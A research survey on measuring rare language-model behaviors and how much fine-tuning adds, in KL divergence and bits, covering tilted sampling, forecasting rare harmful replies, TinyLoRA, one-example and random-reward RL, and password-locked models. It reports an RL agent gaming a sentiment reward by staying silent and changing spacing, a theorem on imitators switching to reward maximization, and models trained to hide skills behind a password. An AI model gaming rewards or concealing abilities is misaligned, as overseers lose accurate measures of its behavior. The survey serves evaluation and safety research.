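The tilted distribution multiplies each story's probability by an exponential of its score, just as the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies a reply's probability by an exponential of its reward. Dorman and colleagues sample from this distribution by repeatedly revising a story. A program cuts the story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors extreme scores as much as the tilt requires. They gradually increase the tilt, then combine the samples from all the tilts to recover the probabilities under the original model.

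They compared this with 4.2 million stories drawn directly, using about 420 million tokens for each method. Tilted sampling measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, and its confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates. Doubling the number of revisions changed some of the estimates for the rarest scores by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are likely right to within a factor of ten, or about 3 bits.

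The stories with the highest scores were often very repetitive. One consisted largely of the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. No human author would write this, but the model gave it a high probability.

The method works well for readability because each revision can make an ordinary story slightly harder to read. A behavior that is either present or absent doesn't change by degrees, and Dorman and colleagues note that one would first have to construct a smoothly varying score that tracks it.

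### Rare prompts

A behavior can also be rare because few prompts produce it. The probability p is then the chance of drawing one of those prompts, and the model's response to each prompt may be deterministic. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They generated random prompts, such as strings of English words or Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token.

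Their models had only one, two or four layers, so they could run each on about 4.3 billion random prompts of each type and obtain nearly exact probabilities. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, or 17 to 30 bits of rarity, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, direct sampling would almost always estimate the probability as zero.

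Two of the methods use importance sampling. One raises the probability of prompt tokens that, on average, increase the target token's score. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find a prompt that produces the target. On ordinary prompts, the simpler one measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score, then fits a bell curve to the gap to estimate the chance that it closes. The more complex one splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts. It pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.

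Both kinds of importance sampling were more accurate than the elaborate extrapolation. The bell-curve method was barely more accurate than giving the same estimate for every token. The walk through whole prompts did best on the larger models, probably because those models' outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, so the unadjusted estimates may be worse.

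The weakness of the elaborate extrapolation may arise because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the recombined samples can give a biased estimate unless the activations follow a joint bell curve or meet a similarly strong condition.

Extrapolation still has a potential advantage. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But anyone who understands the function can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of the chosen output as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

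Developers also want to know how likely the worst query will be to produce a behavior after release, when a model receives many more queries than they can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each of 100 to 1,000 test queries produces a behavior, and use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest among up to 90,000 queries. Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the behavior's surprisal on the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. If the surprisal is 40 bits on the worst of 100 queries and 20 bits on the worst of 1,000, the forecast is 10 bits for 10,000 queries and 5 bits for 100,000.

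Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of 50, or 5.6 bits. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries, was off by a factor of 250. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method based on the ten highest values.

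Most of these probabilities were for one specific sentence of instructions. A single run of the model is enough to compute such a probability, without sampling. Other sentences could convey the same information, so the probability of the behavior may be much higher. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore drew 100 to 500 replies to each query and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the behavior. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the method had a much easier range to cover, because 500 replies can't measure probabilities far below 1 in 500.

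The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. People who adapt their prompts to the model's refusals would violate this assumption.

### Training with a budget of 10 or 20 nats

The other side of the formula is the divergence that training produces. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) fixed this divergence in advance and examined the resulting behavior. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model of Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the reply. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

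Cohen and colleagues capped the agent's KL divergence from the base policy over the whole episode at 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits). They had first tried an ordinary penalty per token but couldn't tune it. A weak penalty had almost no influence once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one prevented the agent from learning anything. The penalty formula for a 0/1 reward has a similarly abrupt transition.

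With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which the classifier rated as neutral, and each one earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the agent was silent only some of the time, even though most of the budget went toward producing silence.

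Cohen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher better than the trained one in 85 percent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 percent at 20 nats, and more complex and unpredictable in 71 percent at 10 nats and 96 percent at 20 nats. The evidence comes from only six training runs, after they discarded a seventh whose agent had earned much less reward.

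Making a model stay silent for a whole conversation takes little selection because a language model tends to continue a pattern. Suppose the base model gives an empty first reply a probability of 1 in 1,000, an empty second reply after that 1 in 20, and later ones nearly 1. A whole conversation of silence then has a probability of about 1 in 20,000 (9.9 nats), however long the conversation lasts. In the experiment too, the agent used much of its budget on the first few replies.

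Real teachers would probably be silent much less often. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. The children's story full of "ru" is further evidence that a model trained to imitate people can be far more likely than they are to do something simple but strange. The number of bits needed to make that behavior typical depends on the model's probability of producing it.

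Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for an idealized imitator, which assigns a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ to each program of L bits and updates on what it observes. If a program fits the data so far, a longer version with added instructions to start maximizing reward after some event that has never happened fits equally well, so no amount of past data can rule it out. If the added instructions have a description length of D bits, the imitator gives the switch to maximizing reward a probability of at least about 2⁻ᴰ, and an agent can make that switch with a divergence from the imitator of at most about D bits.

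The theorem covers an imitator that no one can build, and Cohen and colleagues say their experiment doesn't fully confirm it, because the teacher's silence was simple for reasons other than maximizing the reward. They propose a more cautious base policy, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it and asks for help when those models disagree. No one yet has a practical way to compute such a policy.

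### Why the whole episode counts

Cohen and colleagues also compared longer and shorter conversations with the same total divergence budget. Longer conversations had a smaller divergence per token, but empty replies were about equally frequent in them at 10 nats and more frequent at 20 nats. Once the agent had used part of the budget to switch to silence, a longer conversation contained more silence. They conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

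A budget that is small per token can be large over a long episode. At 0.002 nats per token, an episode of 10,000 tokens has a budget of 20 nats. This is enough to make a behavior with a probability of e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, appear in every episode. At the same rate, an episode of 1,000 tokens has a budget of 2 nats, which could raise the same behavior's probability to at most about 12 percent. An agent that works for a million tokens would have a budget of 2,000 nats.

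Such budgets would allow a model to learn the harmful replies that Angell and colleagues studied. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes with a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Making that answer certain would take a divergence of at least 15.9 nats, which is below Cohen and colleagues' larger budget of 20 nats per reply. Training within that budget would not necessarily move the model in that direction.

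Developers don't always want to use the whole budget. Cohen and colleagues report that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained models on an imperfect reward and used the KL divergence to measure how far optimization had gone. As the divergence grew, the true reward first rose and then fell.

### Measured divergence after reasoning training

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning consistently diverged less from the original model than those trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the probabilities of words that steer an argument, such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning also changed those of many words unrelated to the task.

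In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this is a general tendency. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favors those that diverge little from the base policy. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can move the model arbitrarily far from it. One explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights replies the model already writes, while demonstrations from another source also teach the model their wording.

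Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a model forgets more of its earlier abilities the further it diverges from the base policy, with divergence measured on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. The relationship was much weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27 percent of the variation.

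*Retaining by Doing* measures KL(base‖trained), which hardly depends on a behavior's probability p before training. Its figures may help predict forgetting, but they can't be compared with log(1/p). That comparison requires KL(trained‖base), which averages over the trained model's outputs, and it must be summed over the whole reply.

*Sparse but Critical* found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leaves a model's next-token distributions nearly unchanged at most positions in a reply and shifts them substantially at a few. Changing the tokens at a small fraction of positions was enough to reproduce the accuracy gain in the base model's replies, or to erase it from the trained model's replies. A single changed token can have a large effect because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it.

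The total divergence over a reply can be large even if the divergence is near zero at most positions. Suppose a reply has 5,000 tokens, and the expected divergence is 0.5 nats at 100 of them and 0.001 nats at the rest. The average is only 0.011 nats per token, but the total is about 55 nats, 50 of which come from those 100 tokens.

Most of such a total could be unnecessary for the improvement in accuracy. Raising the success rate on a problem from 30 to 60 percent requires a divergence of at least 0.19 nats. The other 55 or so nats reflect changes in which correct and incorrect replies the model writes, including their length, style and methods. Some of these changes may cause the improvement, since the model has to reason differently to succeed more often. Others may be side effects, and the total doesn't distinguish between them.

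*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of choosing which tokens in the base model's replies to swap for the trained model's. Choosing positions by the size of the divergence between the two models eventually recovered the trained model's accuracy, but choosing them by the signed difference in log-probability, which shows whether training made a token more or less likely, required fewer replacements. Some positions with a large divergence therefore contribute little to the accuracy gain, and the measured KL overstates how much of the change is relevant to solving the problems.

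## Experiments with very few parameters, examples or informative rewards

A measured divergence includes the side effects of training, so it doesn't show how small the useful change could have been. Several groups of researchers have therefore restricted what training can add to a model. They adjusted only a few parameters, trained on a single problem, or assigned rewards at random, and then measured how much of the usual improvement remained.

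### How an adapter shrinks to 13 numbers

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind of small add-on or "adapter", freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers, while the thinnest possible pair contains 8,000. Across a whole model, such pairs still contain millions of numbers.

Morris and colleagues built their 13-number adapter, TinyLoRA, on a smaller version called LoRA-XS. LoRA-XS uses the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. It keeps the r strongest patterns of W and trains only an r-by-r matrix that recombines them. TinyLoRA assembles this small matrix from fixed random matrices P₁, …, Pᵤ and trains only the amount vᵢ of each:

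W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V contain the largest singular values of W and their singular vectors. Morris and colleagues kept the top two singular values in their main experiments. The weight matrices can also share one vector v. A model with 80 layers and 7 adapted matrices in each needs at least 560 trained parameters if every matrix has its own v, but with a shared v it needs only as many as v has entries, which can be one.

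Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76 to 91 percent by training only 13 parameters, and to 95 percent with 120. Training a single parameter added about 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

Morris and colleagues also trained the model on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks. These include MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American high school students.

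| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training all the weights, and training 196 produced 87 percent. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so scores of 16.7 and 20 percent differ by one problem.

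Llama, Meta's family of open models, barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trainable parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85 percent. With 100 trainable parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 60 percent, compared with 74 percent for the Qwen model of the same size. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models for the same performance. They suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trainable parameters than smaller ones to get within 5 percent of their best performance.

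### What the 13 numbers leave out

The GSM8K gain is only 3.6 points, instead of 15, when measured from the paper's higher baseline of 88.2 percent. The paper also lists a 76.0 percent baseline for the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, which may be a coincidence.

Correct answers were already common at either baseline. The minimum divergence is 0.11 bits per problem from the lower baseline and 0.01 bits from the higher one. Even the rise on AIME 2024, from 3.3 to 16 percent, requires a minimum of only 0.19 bits.

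However, these minimums assume that the success rate is the same on every problem. If the base model always solved 76 of 100 problems and solved each of the others with probability 2⁻²⁰, making it always solve 15 of those others would raise accuracy by the same amount, from 76 to 91 percent, but would take an average divergence of at least 3 bits per problem. We would have to sample many replies to each problem that the base model failed to tell the two cases apart.

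The 26 bytes don't include the random matrices, but these contain no information about mathematics, and a program can regenerate them from a short seed. Still, their success suggests that useful changes to the weights are plentiful. In three-dimensional space, a random line usually misses another line, while a random plane usually hits it. In a space of billions of dimensions, a random search along 13 directions would likewise almost always miss a small target. TinyLoRA's search isn't completely random, however, because it recombines the strongest patterns of each weight matrix, which come from the base model.

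The file size doesn't count the search for good training settings either. For each adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best accuracy, averaged over three runs. Choosing one of seven options takes at most 2.8 bits, so counting it would hardly change the description length. The selection may have made the reported accuracies slightly too high, since the best result in any such comparison is partly due to luck. At the same file size, 32-bit numbers gave better results than twice as many 16-bit numbers.

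A short description does provide a guarantee against memorizing the training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain guarantees of this kind. In the simplest version, k bits can describe at most 2ᵏ different models. With 95 percent confidence, none of them scores better on n random training problems than on new ones by more than

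√[(k ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)]

For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the formula gives about 10 percentage points. For an adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers, it gives far more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee also requires that the base model was fixed before anyone drew the problems. If Qwen's pre-training included some of the problems, even a 26-byte change could bring out memorized answers.

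### Why supervised training needs more room

Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning in terms of signal and noise. Supervised fine-tuning has to imitate a demonstration's wording (noise) along with its useful steps (signal). If each token carried 1 bit, a single 208-token solution would fill the 13 trained parameters.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem several times. Features that help it succeed appear more often in the rewarded replies. Irrelevant features appear about equally often in rewarded and unrewarded ones, so the changes they cause roughly cancel over many replies.

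The experiment supports this explanation but does not rule out others, because the demonstrations differed from the model's own replies in two ways: they lacked a reward and came from a different source. Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own outputs might give different results. Fine-tuning a 13-number adapter on the model's own correct solutions would be a fairer test, since the model is already likely to produce such wording.

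Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already knows how to solve these problems and only needs to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. If so, 13 numbers would be enough because they only have to make an existing way of writing more common. All the evidence comes from mathematics, and they say it may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

### Training a random handful of weights

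Donoway and colleagues obtained a similar result by a simpler method in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They trained only a randomly chosen set of weights and measured how much this closed the gap between a model that had only been pre-trained and one with every weight fine-tuned. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap, while closing 95 percent of it took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained weights and the share of the gap closed, across several kinds of task and model families.

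Choosing the weights at random shortens the description, because a short seed is enough to regenerate their positions. Specifying one particular weight among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, so listing 100 carefully chosen positions could take 3,300 bits, about twice the 1,600 bits needed for their new 16-bit values.

The counts are upper limits on how many weights a task needs, because a better choice of weights or a better training method might need fewer. Donoway and colleagues treat each trained weight as part of a code for reaching knowledge that the model already has, and they suggest that the number of weights needed could help distinguish elicitation from teaching. But part of the gap may be due to format, because a model that has only been through pre-training often continues a question with more text instead of answering it. Correcting this could account for much of the improvement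 from training the first few weights.

### Practicing on a single problem

Other experiments limit the number of training examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one geometry problem. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost identical results.

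Training on a single problem still used many replies. Each step drew 1,024 replies to the same problem, and runs lasted up to 2,000 steps, so the longest used about two million replies. To choose promising problems, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each had varied. The ranking wasn't essential, though. They tried training on 14 problems individually, including some from the middle and bottom of the ranking, and in 12 cases accuracy on MATH500 rose by 28 to 38 points.

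Another of the successful problems, about the pressure of wind on a sail, shows how little information the rewards contained. Solving it requires the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58 percent of its replies and 12.8 in 6.3 percent. Making it always answer 12.8 therefore takes about 4 bits. If we treat the model's probabilities as its uncertainty about the answer key, discovering that the key's answer is 12.8 also supplies about 4 bits, and all later rewards only repeat this information.

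*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often bring a model to a large share of its best performance. The wind problem is one such case, but 4 bits about one answer can't contain a method for solving the rest of MATH500, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere.

#### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the improvement came from correcting failures of format. Before training, only about 60 percent of the model's replies on MATH500 put an answer in the required box. A second model that judged the answers without requiring a box found almost the same accuracy, 35.8 percent, so the missing box wasn't the main problem. In one example, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" until it ran out of space and never reached an answer.

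Three quite different treatments corrected much of this behavior:

- Rewarding any reply with a readable final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy on MATH500 by about 29 points.
- Training for 20 steps without any reward, only encouraging more varied choices of tokens, raised it from 36.0 to 63.4 percent.
- Setting the correct answer to the wind problem as 929725, which the model practically never produced, still led to 64.4 percent. This run also encouraged variety.

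All three ended at roughly 63 to 65 percent. Rewarding the answer 12.8 beat rewarding format alone by 7.4 points on MATH500 and by an average of 5.8 points over the six benchmarks. Rewarding the correct value, 12.7, worked about as well. Rewarding 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, led to only 57.0 percent. Rewarding a wrong answer may therefore do more damage when the model can produce that answer.

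The other gains are harder to explain, because the model was already answering the wind problem correctly almost every time before step 100, so later rewards supplied practically no information. Its average score on the six benchmarks still rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By step 1,860, the model was writing long passages of multilingual nonsense around its calculation for the wind problem, but its solutions to test problems remained readable. Wang and colleagues found little improvement after about step 150 without encouraging variety in the model's outputs. They conjecture that the single problem keeps the model's solutions correct while the model explores different ways of writing them.

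The best scores are also somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the highest average score on the test benchmarks. Choosing among 100 versions can add as much as 6.6 bits of selection.

The gains were smaller for two other models. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 40.8 to 45.8 percent, while training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 43.2 percent. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which had already received further training, went only from 73.4 to 74.6 percent with one problem. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3.2 to 43.6 percent with one problem and to 57.2 percent with 1,209. The larger set therefore helped a model that rarely succeeded at the start.

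### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed all information from the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using five rules for scoring its replies. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Change on MATH500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
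| The base model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

GRPO compares replies with one another, so when a coin toss decides the reward, it reinforces the replies that win and penalizes the ones that lose. If most replies are correct, most of the winners and losers alike will be correct, and the effects cancel on average. Coin tosses must therefore have worked for some reason other than most of the rewarded replies being correct.

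Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, although several improved with correct ones. When Shao and colleagues repeated the one-problem experiment on a wider range of models, it also worked consistently for Qwen models but often failed for others.

#### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and then predicts its output without being able to run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 percent of its replies. These replies were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. Training with rewards assigned by coin toss eventually raised the share of replies with code to 95.6 percent.

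This change takes a divergence of only about 0.4 bits per reply. If each kind of reply had kept its original accuracy, the shift toward code would have raised overall accuracy to 59.5 percent, an increase of about half the reported gain. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code mainly on problems that suited it. In a direct test that avoids this problem, making the model begin with a sentence announcing that it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

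The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code in most of its replies, but it was more accurate when it didn't. Under the rewards that changed this habit, switching away from code accounted for 94 percent of its improvement. So the useful habit differs from model to model, and a method that strengthens whatever a model usually does can help one model and harm another.

#### Where the selection came from

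Rewards assigned by coin toss can't favor code, so Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO uses each batch of replies for several updates, and clipping blocks further changes in the same direction once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, such as 20 percent. The limit can block both increases and decreases for a token with probability 0.1, but only decreases for one with probability 0.9, which can't rise by 20 percent without exceeding 1. Random updates can therefore raise the probability of tokens that were already likely.

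When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards produced no reliable improvement in 650 steps. Individual runs were unstable, and some improved or worsened greatly by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. It found the bias from clipping too small to provide a training signal and observed gains in models outside the Qwen family, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes instead that random rewards do less harm to stronger models, because they write fewer wrong replies that could be rewarded by chance.

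A third explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem and reproduced the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which could not have been in Qwen2.5-Math's training data. If a model has memorized an answer, making that answer typical may take very few bits, but this wouldn't show that the model can solve new problems.

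Memorized problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one after a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Each version wrote a set of replies, and a program gave the replies random rewards. The researchers then trained each version on each set 16 times.

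| Who wrote the replies | Version trained | Accuracy before training | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same replies and rewards, so the quality of the replies can't fully explain the difference. The best runs exaggerate the effect, because each was selected as the highest of 16 and probably benefited from luck. The averages avoid this problem, but they may still be skewed upward. A model that starts at 13.5 percent can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so even random changes may raise its average. The earlier version had more room to improve but gained less, so room to improve can't explain the difference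 between the two versions.

The prompt was another source of selection. Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random tokens and trained a later version on coin tosses. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they randomized the whole prompt, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The instruction makes the model write something like a solution, and training can then strengthen that way of writing even without a real problem.

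#### What a fair baseline would be

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the group behind the random-reward experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 19.4 points over the model's default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claims of better reasoning should at least require a trained model to beat the original with good prompting, such as a few worked examples, since prompting requires no training.

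In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability. The low starting accuracy was partly due to the prompt.

The base model's success rate is also a poor predictor of how far training can raise it. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo 2 that both solved 3.5 percent of the arithmetic problems, a rarity of 4.8 bits. After training by the same method with correct rewards, one version reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other reached 55 percent. Perhaps one version solved a few easy problems reliably and the rest almost never, while the other had a small chance on most problems. The two versions may also differ in how readily progress on one problem carries over to others.

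Mao and colleagues describe three stages in OLMo 2's development. Early in pre-training, even correct rewards helped very little. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. Once mid-training began, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains. They interpret this to mean that the model first acquires relevant knowledge and then becomes able to use it with little outside guidance.

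### Skills hidden behind a password

In these experiments, nobody knew beforehand which abilities the base model had. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a way to measure how well elicitation works on models whose abilities are known. The researchers trained models to show certain skills only if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then test whether fine-tuning brought out the hidden skills without the password.

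Guessing a password of eight random lowercase letters would take about 100 billion attempts on average. Fine-tuning can avoid this search by changing what the model does without the password.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several methods of eliciting password-protected skills from models. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting a few examples in the prompt, or writing the beginning of the model's reply, worked moderately well. Activation steering was ineffective, but Angell and colleagues had used it successfully to make harmful replies more common, so its failure here may depend on how the researchers hid the skills.

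Training with rewards alone should fail if a locked model almost never solves a problem without the password, because the first success would take too long to occur. A demonstration avoids this delay by supplying a correct solution immediately. But if the locked model still succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, rewards could start to work at once.

The same obstacle appeared in one of Wang and colleagues' single-problem runs. The problem was so difficult that the model almost never found the answer. Training on it raised accuracy on MATH500 by only 9 points, compared with at least 28 for the problems the model could solve. The rewards probably contributed little even to that 9-point gain, since the model received hardly any.

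## Experiments that measure in bits what fine-tuning adds

The number of trained parameters or training examples limits how much information fine-tuning can add to a model, but fine-tuning may leave most of that capacity unused. Two measures from 2026 are meant to count the added information itself. Donoway and colleagues define excess description length (EDL) in terms of how many bits it takes to send someone the training answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help.

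### Sending a model through its training answers

Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a language model. Alice has fine-tuned hers on n questions and their answers. Bob has only the questions and wants the same fine-tuned model. Sending him its weights could take billions of bits. Alice can instead send the answers and let Bob repeat the training.

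She can also use the model to compress the answers. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, turns a text of probability P into about log₂(1/P) bits, so an answer that the model expects takes up little space. The procedure has four steps:

1. Alice encodes the first answer with the model's probabilities and sends the code.
2. Bob decodes it with his copy, which gives the same probabilities.
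3. Both train their copies on the answer with identical settings, so the copies stay identical.
4. They move on to the next answer, which usually takes fewer bits because the model has improved.

Once Bob has all the answers, he can make further passes over them without receiving anything more.

Some of the bits that Alice sends never help the model to predict anything, because they describe arbitrary details such as the choice between two synonyms. EDL removes them by subtracting what the final model would still need for new answers:

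EDL = Σ log₂(1/Pᵢ) − n × L

Here Pᵢ is the probability that the model gives answer i just before training on it. L is the final model's loss, the average number of bits it uses to encode a new answer from the same source.

Suppose eight answers take 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1 bits, or 21 in total. If a new answer takes L = 1 bit with the final model, eight new answers would take 8 bits, so the EDL is 21 − 8 = 13 bits. If further training passes lower L to 0.75 bits, the EDL rises to 15 bits, although Alice sends nothing more.

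EDL depends on how far the loss falls and on how many examples that takes. If the loss drops from 6 bits to 1 after a single example, the EDL is 5 bits. If it stays at 6 bits for 100 examples and then drops to 1, the EDL is 500 bits. Donoway and colleagues associate a small EDL for a given improvement with elicitation and a large one with teaching.

### Negative values and the choice of training method

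Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average if the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, the test examples are separate draws from it, and no training step raises the model's expected loss on new examples. Alice encodes each answer before the model has trained on it, so the answer's expected code length is the model's expected loss on new examples at that moment. By the third condition, the final expected loss can't be higher. A single measurement can still come out slightly negative by chance.

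The third condition can fail if the learning rate is too high or if the model trains for so long that it memorizes its examples. If memorization raised the final loss in the eight-answer example to 3 bits, the EDL would be 21 − 24 = −3 bits. The condition is also stricter than necessary. Average EDL is n times the difference between the average loss during the first pass and the final loss, so it isn't negative as long as the final loss doesn't exceed that average.

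Two training runs can produce equally good models but have very different EDLs. Suppose the loss starts 5 bits above its final level, and each example closes 10 percent of the remaining gap. Over a long run, the EDL is 5/0.1 = 50 bits. With a learning rate ten times lower, each example might close only 1 percent of the remaining gap, and the EDL would be 500 bits. Donoway and colleagues think the two methods really do differ in how efficiently they extract information, and recommend keeping the method fixed in any comparison. But a badly chosen learning rate could still make an elicited ability look like a taught one.

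The batch size matters for a similar reason. Models usually train on several examples at once, and Alice has to encode a whole batch before either copy learns from it. With a gap of 5 bits per example and batches of 32, the first batch alone adds about 160 bits, even if one example would have been enough.

### Toy models of learning

Donoway and colleagues work through several artificial tasks to show how EDL behaves. In the simplest, the training labels are random choices among k equally likely options. Encoding each training label takes log₂ k bits, and encoding a new label after training takes the same number, so the EDL is zero however long the training lasts. The training labels contain no information about new ones, so memorizing them doesn't improve the model's predictions of new labels.

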